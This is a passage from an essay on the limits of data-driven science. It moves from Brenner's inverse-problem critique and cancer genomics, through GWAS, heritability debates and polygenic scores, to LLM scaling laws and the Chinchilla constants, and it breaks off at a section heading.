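Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology, thought that more data could not close this gap. In *Sequences and consequences*, Brenner (2010) compared the genome project to sending a man to the Moon, where the hard part is getting him back. Obtaining the sequence, he said, had needed only money, machines and management. He mainly criticized the ambitious form of systems biology, whose proponents hoped to measure thousands of molecules at once under many conditions and work out from the results how a cell functions.

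Brenner objected that this is an inverse problem, in which someone observes a system's behaviour and tries to work back to its parts. In a forward problem, someone already knows the parts and their interactions and calculates how the system will behave. Inverse problems often cannot be solved, because many different systems would produce the same observations.

His example was X-ray crystallography, which reveals the structure of a molecule from the way its crystal scatters X-rays. The scattered rays form a pattern of spots, called reflections. Each reflection corresponds to a wave, and adding up the waves gives a map of where the electrons are. In the simplest case, along one line through the crystal, the map is

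ρ(x) = s₁A₁cos(x) + s₂A₂cos(2x) + … + sₙAₙcos(nx)

where each A is the height of a wave and each s, its phase, is either +1 or −1. The detector records only the intensity of each spot, which is A². Squaring removes the sign, so the measurement contains no information about s.

Suppose there are two spots, with intensities 4 and 1. The wave heights must be 2 and 1, but the map could be 2cos(x) + cos(2x), which has one tall peak, or 2cos(x) − cos(2x), which has two lower peaks side by side. Both maps fit the measurements equally well, and more precise measurements would not help. With n spots there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Ten spots give 1,024, which a computer can check, but 300 give about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check. In most protein crystals the phase can be any angle, which makes the problem worse.

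Brenner described three ways to deal with the missing phases:

- Measure them. Crystallographers can do this indirectly, for instance by adding heavy atoms to the crystal and comparing the new pattern with the old one.
- Try every combination, which is feasible only for small n.
- Add knowledge from elsewhere. James Watson and Francis Crick did this when they built their model of DNA.

Checking a model is a forward problem, because one can calculate the pattern it would produce and compare that with the real pattern.

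Brenner thought the situation is much worse for a living cell, because the number of possible models is enormous and no theory narrows them down. Most measurements are inaccurate snapshots of processes that take anything from milliseconds to years. Natural selection also does not act on quantities that make no difference to survival, so some of the numbers a modeller tries to infer may be arbitrary. He concluded that observations can rule out models of a cell but cannot be used to deduce the right one.

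Instead, he proposed to solve the forward problem with a system called Cellmap. Biologists would find out what each part of the cell does and how the parts interact, and then compute the cell's behaviour. He thought this was manageable because proteins work in groups. If a cell has 20,000 kinds of protein chain and they form "devices" of about ten chains each, there are about 2,000 devices to study, or about 200 in each of the cell's ten or so compartments. Pharmacologists at the time predicted a drug's effect on the heart by giving the drug to an animal. With Cellmap, they could follow the signal from the receptor on the cell's surface, through each device, to the contraction of the muscle.

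Researchers at Stanford built a model of roughly this kind in 2012 for one of the simplest known bacteria, which has 525 genes. Nobody has built one for a human cell. Brenner's argument supports a narrower conclusion than his claim that the inverse problem is "impossible to solve", because his own example includes two practical solutions. Biologists can measure what was missing, or disturb the cell and see what changes, as in Lorch and colleagues' proof about gene networks.

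The knowledge people add need not be a theory either. Crystallographers now often start with a shape predicted by AlphaFold and check it against the measured pattern, although AlphaFold does not explain how proteins fold. A prediction without an explanation can therefore help solve an inverse problem if people can check it reliably.

Inferring an AI system's objectives from its answers poses the same difficulty, because systems with different objectives may have given identical answers in every test so far. Even a complete record of the network's workings may not be enough to identify its objectives. The genome was also a complete record, and Brenner thought it "too cryptic" to serve as the basis of a theory.

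### The hypotheses inside a cancer atlas

Weinberg and Golub disagreed about projects like The Cancer Genome Atlas, which began in 2006 with a $100 million pilot. By 2016 it had analysed more than 11,000 samples from 33 types of cancer, comparing each tumour's DNA with DNA from the same patient's healthy tissue. In *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, Plutynski interviewed scientists who worked on the atlas and found that it relied on hypotheses throughout.

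The project's basic assumption was that mutations are the main cause of cancer. Its scientists also distinguished "drivers", mutations that help a tumour grow, from "passengers", which are merely present. They expected about five to eight drivers in each cancer. They took samples at first diagnosis because they assumed the important mutations would be there from the start and would remain. Later results showed that tumours can acquire important changes as they develop.

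The scientists expected drivers to be mutated more often than chance would predict. To calculate what chance would predict, they at first assumed they could use an average background mutation rate for each type of cancer. This was a mistake, and as samples grew, the list of apparent cancer genes became implausibly long. An analysis of 178 lung tumours produced 450 genes, including some for smell receptors. The gene for the muscle protein titin appeared repeatedly.

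Part of the reason was that titin's gene is so long, with about 100,000 coding letters compared with perhaps 1,500 for a typical gene. If a tumour has ten mutations per million letters, titin's gene will contain one on average, and the typical gene only 0.015. Scientists learned to correct for length, but mutation rates also vary between patients and between parts of the genome. A gene of typical length that doesn't contribute to cancer might happen to mutate twice as fast as average. In 100 such tumours it would have about 3 mutations where the average rate predicts 1.5, which could easily be chance. In 1,000 tumours it would have about 30 instead of the predicted 15, which is nearly four standard deviations too many.

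In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated variables, measuring more people weakened the flukes. Here, more patients made a false result look more convincing because the error came from an assumption, not from chance, so a second sample of patients would have produced it again. Researchers solved the problem by estimating how mutation rates vary, which, as Plutynski notes, required the sequencing data.

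The leukaemia researcher Timothy Ley had a similar surprise. The second leukaemia genome his group sequenced had more than 500 mutations present in every cancer cell, and he did not believe they could all matter. He suspected nearly all of them had accumulated harmlessly in a blood stem cell over the patient's life, before the mutation that started the disease. In 2012 his group showed that the number of such mutations rises with age steadily enough to serve as a clock. Sequencing had revealed the mutations, which nobody had predicted, but explaining them took a hypothesis and a test.

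### Did the data change what biologists studied?

Supporters and critics of large projects both expected them to change biology a great deal. Ratti and Stoeger distinguish two ways this could happen. A project may help small laboratories develop hypotheses they already have, or it may guide which hypotheses they pursue. They argue that the Human Genome Project helped laboratories develop existing hypotheses. For example, biologists who want to copy one stretch of DNA need short matching pieces called primers. With the whole sequence available, they can check by computer that a primer will not also stick somewhere else, which saves much trial and error. Ratti and Stoeger support this claim with examples and the project's history, not with a measurement.

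Ratti and Stoeger did measure the atlas's effect. If the atlas had set the agenda, papers on newly identified cancer genes should have increased after its first results appeared in 2008. They took a 2019 catalogue of known cancer genes and counted the papers on each gene up to 2008 and from 2009 to 2015. The two counts had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the genes that were popular before the atlas mostly remained popular afterwards. They also calculated each gene's share of all papers on human genes in five-year periods. The share peaked before 2000 for 61 per cent of the cancer genes, and after 2010 for only 19 per cent. The 223 genes they examined from the atlas's first publication were already among the most studied human genes, with a median rank at the 92nd percentile, and that rank did not change.

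They conclude that biologists had discovered and studied most of today's known cancer genes before the atlas began. The clearest exceptions are IDH1 and IDH2, which molecular biologists had neglected until sequencing projects drew attention to them.

The counts include every paper on a gene, whether or not it was about cancer, so a gene could have been popular long before anyone knew it caused tumours. Ratti and Stoeger also allow that research on cancer genes might have declined without the atlas, and that its main contribution may have been better and cheaper technology. Even if researchers kept studying the same genes, they had not necessarily chosen well in the first place. Earlier work by Stoeger found that many human genes hardly appear in biomedical research, and laboratories often choose a gene because they already have the tools for it or have studied it before. This is the kind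 of waste Goodman worried about, and it weakens Weinberg's case, because hypotheses chosen out of habit can leave a gene like IDH1 unexamined for decades.

### What needed the sequence, and what took longer

The most famous surprise was the number of genes. In the 1990s textbooks often gave a figure of about 100,000. In 2010 Brenner cited about 27,000, only six times as many as a common gut bacterium has, and the current figure for genes that code for proteins is about 20,000. Settling the number required a nearly complete list of genes, which experiments on single genes could not provide. Laboratory work, some of it much older than the project, explained how so few genes can build a human being. Cells can use one gene in several ways, for example by joining different parts of its message to make different proteins. The protein-coding parts make up only about 2 per cent of the genome, and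 according to NHGRI, the US institute that led the project, many of the other regions still have no known function.

The benefits to medicine came slowly. Nature's *The human genome at ten* (2010) reported that when Venter and Francis Collins, who had led the public project, were asked how much the sequence had improved health, both answered "not much". Most cancers had turned out to have their own genetic peculiarities, which made the general cure Dulbecco hoped for less likely. Some of the best-known targeted drugs owed little to the project. The target of Herceptin, which US regulators approved in 1998 for a type of breast cancer, came from earlier work on single genes.

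Where sequencing did provide the lead, a treatment took about ten more years. In 2002, a British team systematically sequencing genes in tumours found BRAF mutations in most melanomas. Biochemists already knew which chain of signals the gene belonged to, and the first drug against the mutant protein reached American patients in 2011. Researchers found IDH1 mutations in brain tumours in 2008. A year later, experiments showed that the altered enzyme makes a substance found only in traces in healthy cells, which gave researchers a mechanism to study. American regulators approved a drug against mutant IDH1 for leukaemia in 2018 and one for brain tumours in 2024.

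The project also left out the differences between people. *Looking back at the first twenty years of genomics* argues that sequence alone could never have been enough, because linking genes to traits requires DNA and health records from many people. Geneticists began collecting both for genome-wide association studies, which compare people's DNA without first guessing which genes matter.

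## Did searching the genome without hypotheses find causes?

Before geneticists could afford to compare whole genomes, they picked a few genes that seemed likely to affect a trait and tested only those. Depression was a popular subject for these "candidate gene" studies. Twin studies suggest that about 37 per cent of the variation in people's liability to depression is associated with genetic differences. Many antidepressants act on the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, so the gene for this protein was an obvious candidate. The gene also has a stretch of repeated DNA that comes in a short and a long version, which laboratories could tell apart cheaply. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with the short version. By 2018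 researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times.

In 2019 a team of geneticists tested such claims on far more people. They took 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression, registered their analysis in advance, and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried eight measures of depression, and checked whether the best-known variants mattered more for people who had suffered childhood abuse, adult trauma or poverty. They found no clear evidence linking any of those variants to depression, with or without hardship. One gene, DRD2, passed a broader test in one sample and failed it in another. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

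Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely, so the team simulated measurement errors. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been random, samples of this size would almost certainly have revealed any effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of detecting. The measures also detected the expected link between childhood trauma and depression, with trauma raising the odds of depression by about 65 per cent.

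The early studies were too small. The median sample in 103 studies of genes and environment from 2000 to 2009 was 345 people. In a 2018 study of depression, the strongest single variant raised the odds by only 4.4 per cent. Researchers would need about 34,100 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 345 people the chance is about 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent chance that a variant with no effect would pass. A positive result from such a study was therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. Yet 96 per cent of first reports were positive, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to repeat them, probably in part because journals prefer positive results.

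The serotonin hypothesis was a reasonable guess for its time, but it was weak because it didn't predict how large the effect of any one variant should be. A researcher who found nothing could try another variant, gene or kind of stress. The failure counts against weak hypotheses tested on small samples, but much less against hypotheses in general, because the team that exposed the problem was also testing hypotheses and had enough data to reject them.

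### How a genome-wide study works

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, does without the guess. Its usual raw material is the single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a position in the genome where some people have one chemical letter and some have another. Since people inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, a person can have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given letter at most positions. Researchers read a few hundred thousand SNPs from each volunteer's DNA with a cheap chip, and software fills in millions more by comparison with fully sequenced genomes. Then, for each SNP separately, they fit an equation such as

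y = a + bx + cz + error

where y is the trait, x is the number of copies and z stands for things to adjust for, such as age, sex and ancestry. The number they want is b, the average difference in the trait that goes with each extra copy.

The adjustment for ancestry matters because history can produce a correlation between DNA and almost anything. If half the volunteers are Dutch and half are Portuguese, the Dutch will be taller on average, and every variant that happens to be more common in the Netherlands will appear to increase height.

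The number of tests is the other danger. A million tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about 50,000 flukes, which is the problem of spurious correlation on a grand scale. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. If no variant had any effect, the chance of even one false hit in the whole study would then be

1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 4.9 per cent

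The genome has more than a million common variants, but neighbouring ones are so closely correlated that testing them all in people of European descent amounts to roughly a million independent tests.

To pass, an estimate must lie about 5.5 standard errors from zero, compared with about 2 at the 5 per cent level. This takes roughly five times as many people, so the depression variant that needed 34,100 at the 5 per cent level would need about 170,000. Geneticists therefore pooled data and recruited from biobanks, which hold DNA and health records from hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

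Hits that pass this threshold usually replicate, although detecting a small effect again also requires a large sample. The 2019 team tested the 16 leading hits from an earlier depression GWAS in a separate British sample. Three replicated, which was within the range of two to seven that the team had calculated it would see if all 16 were real.

### Why a hit marks a stretch of DNA

Parents pass on their chromosomes in long pieces, so variants that lie close together tend to stay together for thousands of years. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. It makes GWAS affordable, because one SNP on the chip can stand in for its neighbours. *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* explains that the variant with the strongest association is therefore probably a neighbour of the causal one and may have no biological function itself.

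Suppose the estimate for a causal variant averages 7 standard errors from zero, and a neighbouring variant with no effect shares 90 per cent of its variation. The neighbour's estimate will average about 6.6 standard errors from zero, and in roughly one study in eight it will be the larger of the two by chance. A stretch of DNA may contain dozens of such neighbours. With four times as many people, any one neighbour would have the larger estimate in only about one study in eighty. But if two variants always occur together, adding more people cannot show which one is causal, just as better measurements could not recover the missing signs in Brenner's inverse problem.

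A GWAS hit is still better evidence of a cause than the correlation between spinach and muscle. Depression can't alter the DNA a person inherited, so the effect can't run backwards. If researchers have accounted for ancestry and family background, something in or near the marked stretch of DNA probably does influence the trait. Rare variants support this, because they are closely correlated with fewer other variants and often have larger effects. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found 75 uncommon variants that affect height. Of these, 64 (85 per cent) lay within 35,000 letters of a common variant that GWAS had already found, although regions that close to those common variants cover only about 21 per cent of the genome.

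### Missing heritability

Twin studies had given geneticists a rough idea of how much to expect, and the early hits explained so much less that many wondered what was wrong. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so the classic estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations for a trait. If identical twins' heights correlate at 0.9 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, heritability is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait.

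*15 years of GWAS discovery* (Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues, 2023) describes how little of the variation in height the known variants first explained. In 2010, people who were one standard deviation higher on a score built from the GWAS hits were 2.2 cm taller on average. Height has a standard deviation of about 6.5 cm, so the score accounted for (2.2/6.5)², or about 11 per cent, of the variance. Geneticists called the remaining heritable variance "missing heritability". By 2022, a GWAS of 5.4 million people had found 12,111 common variants for height, which together account for about 40 per cent of the variance among people of European ancestry. Studying more people of that ancestry should add little to what common variants explain. But 40 per cent is about half the heritability that twin studies suggest, and a height predicted from the score can easily be wrong by 10 cm.

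Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, looked for the other half in whole genomes. They analysed 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank and about 40 million variants, including some so rare that only 1 chromosome in 10,000 carries them. Even unrelated people differ slightly in how much DNA they share. For their main estimate, the team measured how far people with more similar genomes also had more similar traits, which they could do without identifying the individual variants that matter. Across 34 traits, variants in the genome accounted for on average about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same biobank. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points of this and rare ones 20. For 15 traits, the genome-based and relative-based estimates did not differ significantly.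 For height, the heritability estimate was 0.71 from genomes and 0.88 from relatives.

### Eighty-eight per cent of what?

Geneticists disagree about whether this result solves the problem, mainly because they disagree about how much heritability there was to find. Wainschtein and colleagues' 34 estimates from relatives average only about 0.33, after corrections for gene interactions and for people's tendency to choose partners like themselves. Twin studies of similar traits usually give 0.5 to 0.6, and the same genomes would account for only about half of that.

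*The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post, argues that the twin studies are wrong. It compares the average results of several methods:

| Method | What researchers compare | Average heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | Identical and fraternal twins | 50–60% |
| Kinship | Close and distant relatives | 41–42% |
| Siblings | Brothers and sisters who by chance share more or less DNA | About 30% |
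| Parents and child | People's DNA, after allowing for their parents' DNA | About 30% |
| Whole genomes | Unrelated people | About 30% |

Differences between families affect the sibling and parent methods much less, because chance decides which half of each parent's DNA a child receives. Both methods should also pick up most of the effect of very rare variants, and the sibling method would include interactions between genes. Since their results agree with the whole-genome figure, the post concludes that neither rare variants nor gene interactions can explain the gap, and that twin studies have counted some effects of environment as genetic.

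Three methods with different weaknesses agree, which is good evidence about the average trait but weaker evidence about any particular one. The averages come from different countries and mostly different traits, and the twin figures come from older papers, not from the same volunteers. For body mass index, the sibling estimates are 39 to 55 per cent, well above the 29 to 34 per cent from unrelated people, so interactions may matter for that trait. In the comments, a reader who defended twin studies asked what difference in upbringing could be large enough to explain the gap, and the post doesn't identify one.

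A genetic estimate for education can easily include effects that aren't genetic. Whole-genome estimates for years of schooling and for a test of reasoning fell from between 48 and 61 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent after the team allowed for ancestry and for where in Britain people were born. The estimate for height hardly changed. People in different places have slightly different DNA and also different schools, and a statistical method cannot separate their effects on education unless somebody thinks to include geography. Even the corrected figure may be too high, because a study of about 80,000 pairs of siblings estimated 7.6 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

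Whichever side is right, the whole-genome method captures heritability without explaining it. It estimates how much of a trait's variation is associated with differences in DNA, but most of the variants responsible remain unknown.

### From a place to a gene

Geneticists can't explain a hit until they know which gene it affects. About 90 per cent of the variants that GWAS has found lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many of them probably alter how active a gene is, and that gene may be some distance away. The best-known common variants associated with obesity lie inside a gene called FTO, which researchers at first took to be the cause. Later experiments suggested that the variants mainly affect IRX3 and IRX5, two genes further along the chromosome.

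Mountjoy, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *An open approach to systematically prioritize causal variants and genes*, analysed 133,441 published hits. For 729 of them, about 0.5 per cent, they could narrow the signal to one variant in the coding part of a gene and connect it with that gene alone. These are the clearest cases. Many other hits have a likely gene but weaker evidence, so geneticists know the gene for more than 0.5 per cent of hits. Mountjoy and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on 445 hits whose genes experts had already identified, and it identified causal genes better than a simple rule based on distance.

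Rare variants can also help identify which gene is involved. GWAS had already linked the region around the gene FGF18 to height through seven common variants, each of which changes height by less than 0.3 cm. Hawkes and colleagues found a cluster of rare variants in the gene's control region, some of which change height by several centimetres. These larger effects made it much more likely that FGF18 was the gene responsible.

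### What if nearly every gene matters?

A complete list of genes might still explain little. Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model in 2017 to account for the enormous number of hits. They divided genes into core genes, which act directly on a trait, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by changing the activity of core genes. Genes in a cell regulate one another through such a dense network that almost any active gene may have some influence on a core gene. The effect of a peripheral gene x on a trait is then a sum over all the core genes it can reach:

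γ(x) = β(x→1)γ(1) + β(x→2)γ(2) + …

Here γ is a gene's effect on the trait, and β(x→1) is gene x's effect on the activity of core gene 1 through every route in the network.

Each peripheral effect is tiny, but there are very many. Suppose five variants in core genes each change a trait by 0.2 units, and 2,500 variants in peripheral genes each change it by 0.02. If all the variants are equally common, the two groups' contributions to the variance are proportional to 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and 2,500 × 0.02² = 1. Five-sixths of the heritability would then come from genes with no direct connection to the trait. A GWAS would find both kinds of variant, but its results would not distinguish between them.

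Evidence for the network is growing. *Trans-eQTLs reveal the architecture of human gene regulatory networks* (2026) reports that, in 43,301 blood samples, the activity of 56 per cent of expressed genes varied with distant DNA variants. This doesn't prove that peripheral genes account for most of the heritability. Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that common diseases may not have a small set of core genes. Even Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun, who use the model, say in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) that the core genes and the routes leading to them are unknown for most traits.

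### Knocking down every gene

In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Stanford geneticist Mineto Ota compared GWAS results to a map that shows a starting point and a destination but no roads. His team tried to fill in the roads for one trait, the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell. They combined two sources of evidence in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of work later published in *Nature*.

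One source was data on about 450,000 people in the UK Biobank. For any given gene, a few of them have a broken copy, and comparing those few with everyone else gives an estimate of γ, including its direction. The other source was an earlier team's experiment on a line of leukaemia cells that resemble young red blood cells. The team turned down nearly every active gene, one gene per cell, and measured how the activity of the others changed. This gives an estimate of β, and because it comes from an intervention, it shows which gene affects which.

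The team first tried HBA1, which codes for part of haemoglobin. If turning down another gene reduces the activity of HBA1, people with a broken copy of that gene should have less haemoglobin. Across 9,498 genes, the effect on HBA1 and the effect on haemoglobin in people were correlated far more strongly than chance would explain. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on haemoglobin in people, seven had a measurable effect on HBA1, all in the predicted direction.

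They then grouped genes whose activity rises and falls together into 60 "programs" and built a causal diagram with three main routes to the trait: haemoglobin production, cell division, and autophagy, the process by which a cell breaks down its own parts. The diagram correctly predicted the direction of effect for 43 of the 59 leading genes, compared with about 30 expected by chance. It also explained why the gene SUPT5H has such a large effect. It switches on haemoglobin production and holds back both autophagy and a late stage of cell division, and all three changes increase the haemoglobin in each cell. People with a broken copy of the gene can develop a condition like thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia.

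A list of the cell division genes involved would have been misleading, because it could not have predicted their effects on haemoglobin. Genes that switch on the stage in which a cell copies its DNA tend to increase haemoglobin per cell, while the genes that do the copying tend to reduce it. The team's explanation is that reducing the activity of the first group changes how long the stage lasts, whereas reducing the activity of the second damages division and slows it, which leaves fewer but larger red cells.

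This is a mechanistic explanation, though a coarse and limited one. The diagram's direction was wrong for 16 of the 59 genes. Haemoglobin is an easy case because biologists already knew its core genes. The leukaemia cells were informative about red-cell traits but gave almost no information about other blood cells such as lymphocytes. Most of the evidence came from broken genes rather than ordinary GWAS hits. Among the 200 strongest regulators of HBA1, genes with significant effects when broken were about six times as common as expected, while GWAS hits were only about twice as common.

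Experiments on other cells are under way. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* describes a similar experiment on immune cells taken from people, in which researchers targeted 7,664 genes and kept usable data from about two million cells. Genome-wide searches found a broader set of effects than researchers would otherwise have had, but explaining those effects took interventions.

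### Choosing drugs

Drug development tests whether genetic associations are close enough to causes to be useful. About 10 per cent of drug programmes that reach human trials end in approval. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. For 2,166 of them, genetic evidence linked the target's gene to the same or a very similar disease. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first trials to the market. If 9 in 100 unsupported programmes succeeded, about 23 in 100 supported ones would.

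The size of the genetic effect made no difference to a drug's chance of success. Variants in the gene HMGCR change cholesterol only slightly, but statins, which block the enzyme it codes for, lower cholesterol a great deal. Drugs did better when researchers were surer which gene was responsible. Success was 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, and for GWAS hits the advantage grew with confidence in the link to a particular gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had also found that approval was more than twice as likely when the causal gene was clear.

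Most of the genetic evidence in Minikel and colleagues' data appeared after the drug programmes had begun, so their result is mainly retrospective. Knowing that a drug works can't bias a GWAS towards its target, because a GWAS searches the whole genome, but it might bias the researchers who decide which nearby gene is responsible. However, King and colleagues found that evidence from single-gene diseases predicted later successes. Genetic support is still far from guaranteeing a successful drug. Larger studies of type 2 diabetes added 645 genes to the 217 already known, but only two of the new genes were targets of drugs already on the market.

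More elaborate evidence about a gene did not always make it a better guide to drug approval. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing a gene near a hit against the outcomes of past drug programmes for 992 target-disease pairs. Targets that were the nearest gene had 3.8 times the odds of approval. Those chosen by a machine-learning score, a later version of the one Mountjoy and colleagues developed, had 3.4 times the odds. A third method, which looks for variants that affect both the disease and a nearby gene's activity, seems closer to a mechanism but did not predict approval. The comparison may favour the nearest gene somewhat, because companies have often chosen targets that way.

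So a company can benefit from knowing that a gene matters without knowing how. But the company uses the genetic hint only to choose which drugs to test, and the trials then reveal most of the mistakes.

### Scores that fail in other populations

A polygenic score uses GWAS results for prediction with no attempt to find causes. It multiplies the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and adds up the results:

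S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

These scores can be quite informative. People with the highest scores for height are about 23 cm taller on average than people with the lowest, even among volunteers who took no part in the original GWAS, provided they have similar ancestry. Among people of European ancestry, 12,111 variants account for 40 per cent of the variance in height, but in other populations they account for only about 10 to 20 per cent.

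Much of the loss arises because markers track causal variants less closely in some populations than in others. If a marker has a correlation of 0.9 with a causal variant in the population that geneticists studied, it captures 81 per cent of the variation the causal variant produces. In a population with a different history, the correlation may be only 0.3, and the marker then captures 9 per cent, even if the causal variant has the same effect in both populations. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite calculations that such differences explain between 25 and 80 per cent of the accuracy lost when scores from Europeans are applied to people of Asian or African ancestry.

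Differences in people's lives may explain some of the rest. Genetic effects on major depression correlate at only about 0.4 between East Asian and European populations. Variants that increase body weight tend to go with a higher risk of depression in Europeans and a lower risk in East Asians, possibly because the two cultures regard weight differently. Scores can also lose accuracy between groups with the same ancestry. Genetic effects on depression correlate at about 0.76 between such groups of volunteers, which is enough to make a score 42 per cent (1 − 0.76²) less accurate in a new group.

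This is a clearer example of distribution shift than Google Flu Trends, because geneticists can measure how much accuracy the scores lose and partly explain why. They can recover accuracy without learning any mechanism by running new studies in the populations concerned, and biobanks in Japan, China and Taiwan have begun to supply the data. Finding causal variants should also help. Hawkes and colleagues tested their variants, many of them rare and so less likely to be mere markers, on Americans of European, African and mixed American ancestry. Of the 138 variants with a detectable effect, 137 shifted the trait in the same direction as in Britain. Matching the direction is a weaker test than predicting the size of the effect, but we would expect this result if many of these variants are causes.

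Geneticists could predict part of this failure without understanding growth, because they knew why the score worked. Population genetics explains why a marker and a causal variant tend to be inherited together, and it predicts that their correlation will weaken in people whose ancestors had a different history. Researchers have no comparable theory for effects that depend on culture or environment, so they usually discover that loss of accuracy by testing the score on new people.

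## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Like polygenic scores, scaling laws predict without explaining. Developers fit a curve to the losses of smaller models and extend it to forecast a larger model's loss. These forecasts are the best predictions that scale-first empiricism has produced. Developers rely on them because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, and must choose its size and the amount of data beforehand.

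### From learning curves to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger shares of the available data. In all four fields, the error followed a power law. It was proportional to m^(−b), where m is the number of training examples and the exponent b is a constant.

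Theorists had predicted this shape, but they mostly expected the exponent b to be 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models follow power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, while the shape of the network (many narrow layers or a few wide ones) hardly mattered. For developers with ten times as much computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. In line with this advice, developers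 built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They predicted that, with the computation DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times the data would do better. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. This was a real prediction because Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model they had based it on.

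Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake mainly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule whatever the amount of data, which made shorter training look less effective than it is. Many of their models were also very small, and the curve bends slightly as models grow. Developers had no theory that could show which of the two extrapolations to trust, so they needed a larger experiment to settle the matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis and found that its recommendations held up.

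### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

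The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the last two terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14 to 16 per cent.

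Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked these constants by reading the data off the colours of a published graph. The constants fitted the recovered points badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the program that estimated them had stopped too early. The corrected equation is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

| Loss calculated for | Published constants | Corrected constants |
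|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Both versions correctly rank Chinchilla ahead of Gopher, but they disagree more when extrapolated far beyond the data. Their estimates of the lowest possible loss differ by about 0.13, which is as large as the improvement the published constants predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. The published constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used. The corrected constants agree with the ratio of 20. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.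 A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

### Why the curve has this shape

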